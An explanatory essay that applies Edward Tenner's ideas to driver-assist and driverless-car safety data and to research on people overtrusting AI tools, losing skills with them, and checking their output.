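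Neither Ford braked automatically. The NTSB judged that the cars' emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The driver was therefore the only backup when one was most needed. More instruction would probably not have helped, since the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. The agency argues that experience can make matters worse, because drivers learn to trust the system on easy stretches of road.

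Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, collects crash reports from manufacturers. But the NTSB found that manufacturers learn of crashes late and report them inconsistently, so the data are probably incomplete.

Insurance claims and police records are more informative. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes in the Nissan and BMW models it studied. The records do not suggest that it made these cars more dangerous either. Nissan Rogues with the system had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, but the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to turn the system on, and these cars were also more likely to have good headlights. The records did not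 show whether the system was on during a crash, and the cars were five to 11 years old, so newer systems may do better.

### Seat belts, brakes and risk compensation

The same IIHS research found a clear benefit from automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close. Rogues with this feature and a collision warning had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them. Drivers with automatic emergency braking still do the driving, so they stay in practice, and the system handles the long wait for a rare event, which would bore a person.

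Rear-end crashes would probably not have halved with emergency braking if drivers had fully cancelled the benefit by driving less carefully, as some risk analysts would expect. This fits Tenner's 2025 judgment that long-term safety data contradict this idea, known as risk compensation, for seat belts and antilock brakes. He made an exception for novelties, and in Harvard Magazine he recalls a colleague showing off antilock brakes to him on an icy back road.

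Partial automation does not seem to follow Tenner's pattern of early recklessness that wears off. In two of the three groups of Volvo drivers, distraction increased in the second half of the month, and in the third it stayed level at more than 30 per cent of the time. A month is short, and the habit may still fade. But unlike a seat belt, partial automation removes most of the driver's work, and the driver must still keep watch. So Tenner can be right about seat belts and still have reason to worry about supervised automation.

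### Cars that nobody supervises

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. Passengers do not have to watch the road. Remote staff can send guidance when a car's software cannot resolve a situation, but no one is on standby to brake.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Companies report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while people fail to report about half their crashes to the police, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the injury crash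 rate was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's advantage varied from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4 per cent higher.

The judgement about what people would report is subjective, and the rate rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, none of them on freeways. Waymo's own, more recent figures cover about 271 million miles in five areas through June 2026. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed. Waymo chose that benchmark, but its figures agree in direction with the independent study.

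This is strong evidence against Tenner's reluctance to pursue complete automation, at least on city streets the system was built to handle. In the model's terms, Waymo has made the machine's error rate so low that, even without a human check, it does better than the average driver. An attentive supervisor might still improve on that. Of Waymo's 89 crashes serious enough to report, 25 happened under human supervision, but Waymo does not publish its supervised mileage, so nobody outside the company can compare the crash rates with and without supervision.

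Tenner's balance also depends on how people and machines divide the work. Partial automation is a compromise that gives people the task they do worst. Emergency braking is a better one, and partial automation may improve if drivers keep some of the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems stayed on while they steered were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These figures rely on what owners said they would do, and the owners had chosen their own cars.

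Tenner's condition of good training is easier to meet in flying than in driving. An airliner has two professionals in the cockpit, and the crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the alarm and the crash. A car at 75 miles per hour covers about 110 feet every second, so a driver who looks up and sees a stationary car ahead may have no time to use any skill.

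## AI tools, overtrust and the errors people miss

Someone who asks an AI tool for a diagnosis or a piece of code usually has time to check the answer, while a driver who looks up too late may have no time to act. But a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so the user has to look for mistakes and know enough to recognize them.

### What Tenner has said about AI

Most of Tenner's remarks on AI date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He told Knowledge at Wharton that people easily become dependent on technology, taking whatever a program suggests and overlooking more unusual possibilities. He thought this problem predated computers, and gave the example of publishers who turned down the Harry Potter books because they didn't fit the usual pattern of a successful children's book. By Tenner's account, the editor who bought the series did so only after his own eight-year-old daughter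 wrote an ecstatic review. The rejections were more a missed opportunity than a case of overtrust, since the publishers had no clear evidence that their routine was misleading them. KERA's *As Algorithms Get Smarter, Do We Get Dumber?*, a notice for a radio interview with Tenner, also describes missed opportunities and wasted effort as the drawbacks of leaving thinking to algorithms.

In a TED talk transcribed in Amara's *How to make inefficiency work for us*, Tenner notes that pattern-recognition software can mistake a school bus seen from the wrong angle for a punching bag, and that people then spend time ruling out the error. Hospital staff who keep checking false alarms get tired and neglect real patients. Laubach summarises the 2018 book as arguing that AI brings the greatest efficiency only when it is properly aligned with human intuition. This leaves open what to do when the two disagree.

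Tenner's most recent advice comes from Inside CVC's *Edward Tenner on Unintended Consequences, Deep Organizations, and Boardroom Risk*, a podcast episode of 15 February 2026. Asked what company boards should consider before approving an innovation, he put reversibility first. He advised launching new technologies of any kind carefully, monitoring them, and being ready to retreat quickly if a danger appears. In its episode notes, Inside CVC recommends the discussion to boards "facing AI acceleration", but when a host asked for today's equivalent of the Hindenburg's smoking lounge in fields such as AI, Tenner talked about the Hindenburg.

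Tenner does not appear to have published anything on chatbots. The selected essays on his website cover top hats, bar codes and the Panama Canal, but not generative AI. Applying his argument to chatbots therefore largely means inferring from what he said about earlier tools.

### Proverbs and tacit knowledge

One of Tenner's 2018 claims has aged badly. He told Knowledge at Wharton that a little kid can explain "a stitch in time saves nine", but that this would be much harder for an algorithm unless someone had programmed in a database with the saying's meaning. He thought it was impossible to build people's tacit knowledge into AI systems. He told The Verge that this gap between children and the most advanced machine learning was one of the most exciting things about being human.

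Language models have largely closed the gap in tacit knowledge between people and machines. Programmers don't have to put this knowledge into words, because the models learn from enormous numbers of examples of people using it. The models can also interpret sayings that are new to them. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, gave GPT-4 metaphors from Serbian poetry in English translation. Judges who did not know that a machine was involved rated its interpretations above those of college students. Models have improved a great deal since then.

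A narrower point about unrecorded knowledge still holds. A family doctor may know that a patient always plays down pain, but a model cannot use that fact unless someone supplies it.

The proverbs are not essential to Tenner's claim about dependence, because people can come to rely on a machine whether or not it understands anything. A machine that interprets proverbs well gives them more reason to rely on it.

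### Learning with the answer at hand

Tenner began his argument about learning with simpler tools. He told Knowledge at Wharton that calculators can be great for removing tedium but, by eliminating steps, risk turning mathematical thinking into a black box. He liked the slide rule as something in between. His first boss at Princeton University Press, Herb Bailey, kept using one because it let him visualise a range of scenarios. Tenner's example of desirable difficulty was taking notes in longhand. A student who types a lecture word for word gets what psychologists call fluency, which he said "does not necessarily translate into understanding".

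The evidence for these examples is weaker than Tenner suggested. Ellington (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators*, pooled 54 studies of schoolchildren and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without them. Urry and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*, repeated the best-known experiment on note-taking. Students with laptops copied more of the lecture verbatim but scored about as well afterwards as students who wrote by hand. Tenner also told The Verge that less legible text might make people concentrate more. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) pooled experiments on hard-to-read text and found no overall benefit to learning. Difficulty probably helps only when the extra effort goes into the material itself, as when students try to recall an answer before looking it up.

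AI assistants remove that kind of effort. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI help. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The unassisted group ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned to find faults.

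How programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who handed the work over scored below 40 per cent on average, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked about the code it had written, averaged 65 per cent or more. The comparison is only suggestive, because the programmers chose their own approach and the keener ones may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment measured whether people failed to learn a skill over about an hour, not whether they lost one they already had. The result ran against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which employed both authors and sells AI coding tools.

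A larger trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in mathematics among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam without the chatbot. They did not think they had learned less. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answer. They did 127 per cent better than the book-only group in practice and about as well in the exam.

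The hints removed the harm, but the extra success in practice brought no measurable gain in the exam. This would probably not surprise Tenner, who told Knowledge at Wharton about Thomas Edison. Edison considered textbooks only 3 per cent efficient and started a company to teach science with motion pictures. Tenner thinks the company failed because Edison had never taught a class.

### Can people retreat from a tool?

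Tenner's advice to be ready to retreat assumes that somebody can still do the work without the tool. In the podcast he gave part of an answer to how organisations can keep such people, though he was not talking about AI. Deep organisations, as he calls them, keep more expertise than they need from day to day. At IBM he met a leading keyboard designer who had little contact with the people building keyboards but whom the company wanted at hand. In an emergency, Tenner said, "you can't wait to train a new crop of PhDs".

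*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, comes close to testing how well doctors work without AI once they have started using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, and the doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

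| Examinations | Number | Share finding at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a fall of six percentage points is serious if the software caused it. The bottom row of the table gives reason to doubt that it did, because even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before without it. Either their own performance fell by more than the software could make up, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients. The workload did rise, from 795 examinations to 1,382 in the same length of time, and busy doctors may look less carefully. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so it cannot separate these explanations.

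Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. If the software was the cause, they had more likely got used to waiting for it to flag adenomas. In Tenner's terms that is a lapse of attention, more like the Volvo drivers' growing distraction than the airline pilots' weakened navigation skills. Doctors might recover their attention within days of being told about the problem, but would need retraining to recover a lost skill.

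This loss of skill has to be weighed against the software's benefits. Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, pooled 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44 per cent of patients with such software and 36 per cent without it, though they also removed more harmless growths when using it. A hospital that keeps the software running may well be better off even if its doctors get worse at working without it. But the hospital is then committed to the software, which Tenner's idea of reversibility is meant to avoid.

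### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested overtrust among 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

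Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians had the facts of each case in front of them, so this fits the definition of overtrust. The result also counts against training as a remedy, at least training about AI in general.

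The trial measures how people respond when the AI's advice is wrong. In the error-rate model for supervised machines, this corresponds to the share of errors that the person catches. The trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups had it and ChatGPT does not normally get half of its recommendations wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20, 25 and 46 per cent respectively. This supports Tenner's view that people who know a job well are better placed to supervise a machine doing it. But bad suggestions still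 misled the most experienced readers more than half the time, so preserving skills would solve only part of the problem.

### When a human check still adds accuracy

People who check a machine can also spoil a right answer. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The check improves accuracy only if

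*r* × (1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*

When a machine is right half the time, people checking its answers improve the results if they correct a larger share of the wrong answers than they spoil of the right ones. When it is right 99 per cent of the time, the share of wrong answers they correct has to be more than 99 times the share of right answers they spoil.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) gives some measured values for *a*. Microsoft's diagnostic system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. To avoid lowering the system's accuracy on the hard cases, a physician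 checking it would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. A physician who is right about a third of the time may not manage that by second-guessing every answer.

The physician could still help by intervening rarely and for a good reason, such as when the record belongs to another patient. Simulated cases leave out most such errors, because their information is correct and the patient never forgets to mention something. Microsoft's result is therefore strong evidence that the system reasons better than generalists from the facts it is given, but much weaker evidence that nobody needs to check those facts.

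Earlier experiments support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were more accurate, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments predate the current models, and as models improve, a general human check should help on fewer tasks.

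*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) provides contrary evidence from real work. It followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. If developers had been approving much worse code, that share should have risen. However, a constant share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversions, and a developer can meet a target by splitting work into smaller changes. More importantly for Tenner's argument, developers revert only the mistakes that someone has noticed.

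Another option is to have one machine check another, the redundancy Tenner recommends. But language models' errors are not very independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, much as the three speed probes on Air France 447 flew through the same ice. A second model catches some errors, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems.

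Changing how people receive the advice may be more useful. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried designs that made people wait for the AI's recommendation or commit to an answer before seeing it. These designs reduced overtrust more than adding explanations did, but people liked them least. Such obstacles are desirable difficulties in Tenner's sense, though a company selling an AI tool has little reason to build in a feature its customers dislike.

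### Requiring authors to explain their papers

An institution can impose such a difficulty where a company would not. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has done so for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee lets authors and reviewers use AI, but every submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

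The rules are experimental and are not based on the work of Tenner, who told Knowledge at Wharton in 2018 that the balance between algorithms and human judgement depends on people's own behaviour and "is not something that can be decided by policy". They did not keep submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. The video requirement at least gives authors a reason to learn what is in their own papers, but an author can still rehearse a script or clearly explain an incorrect proof.
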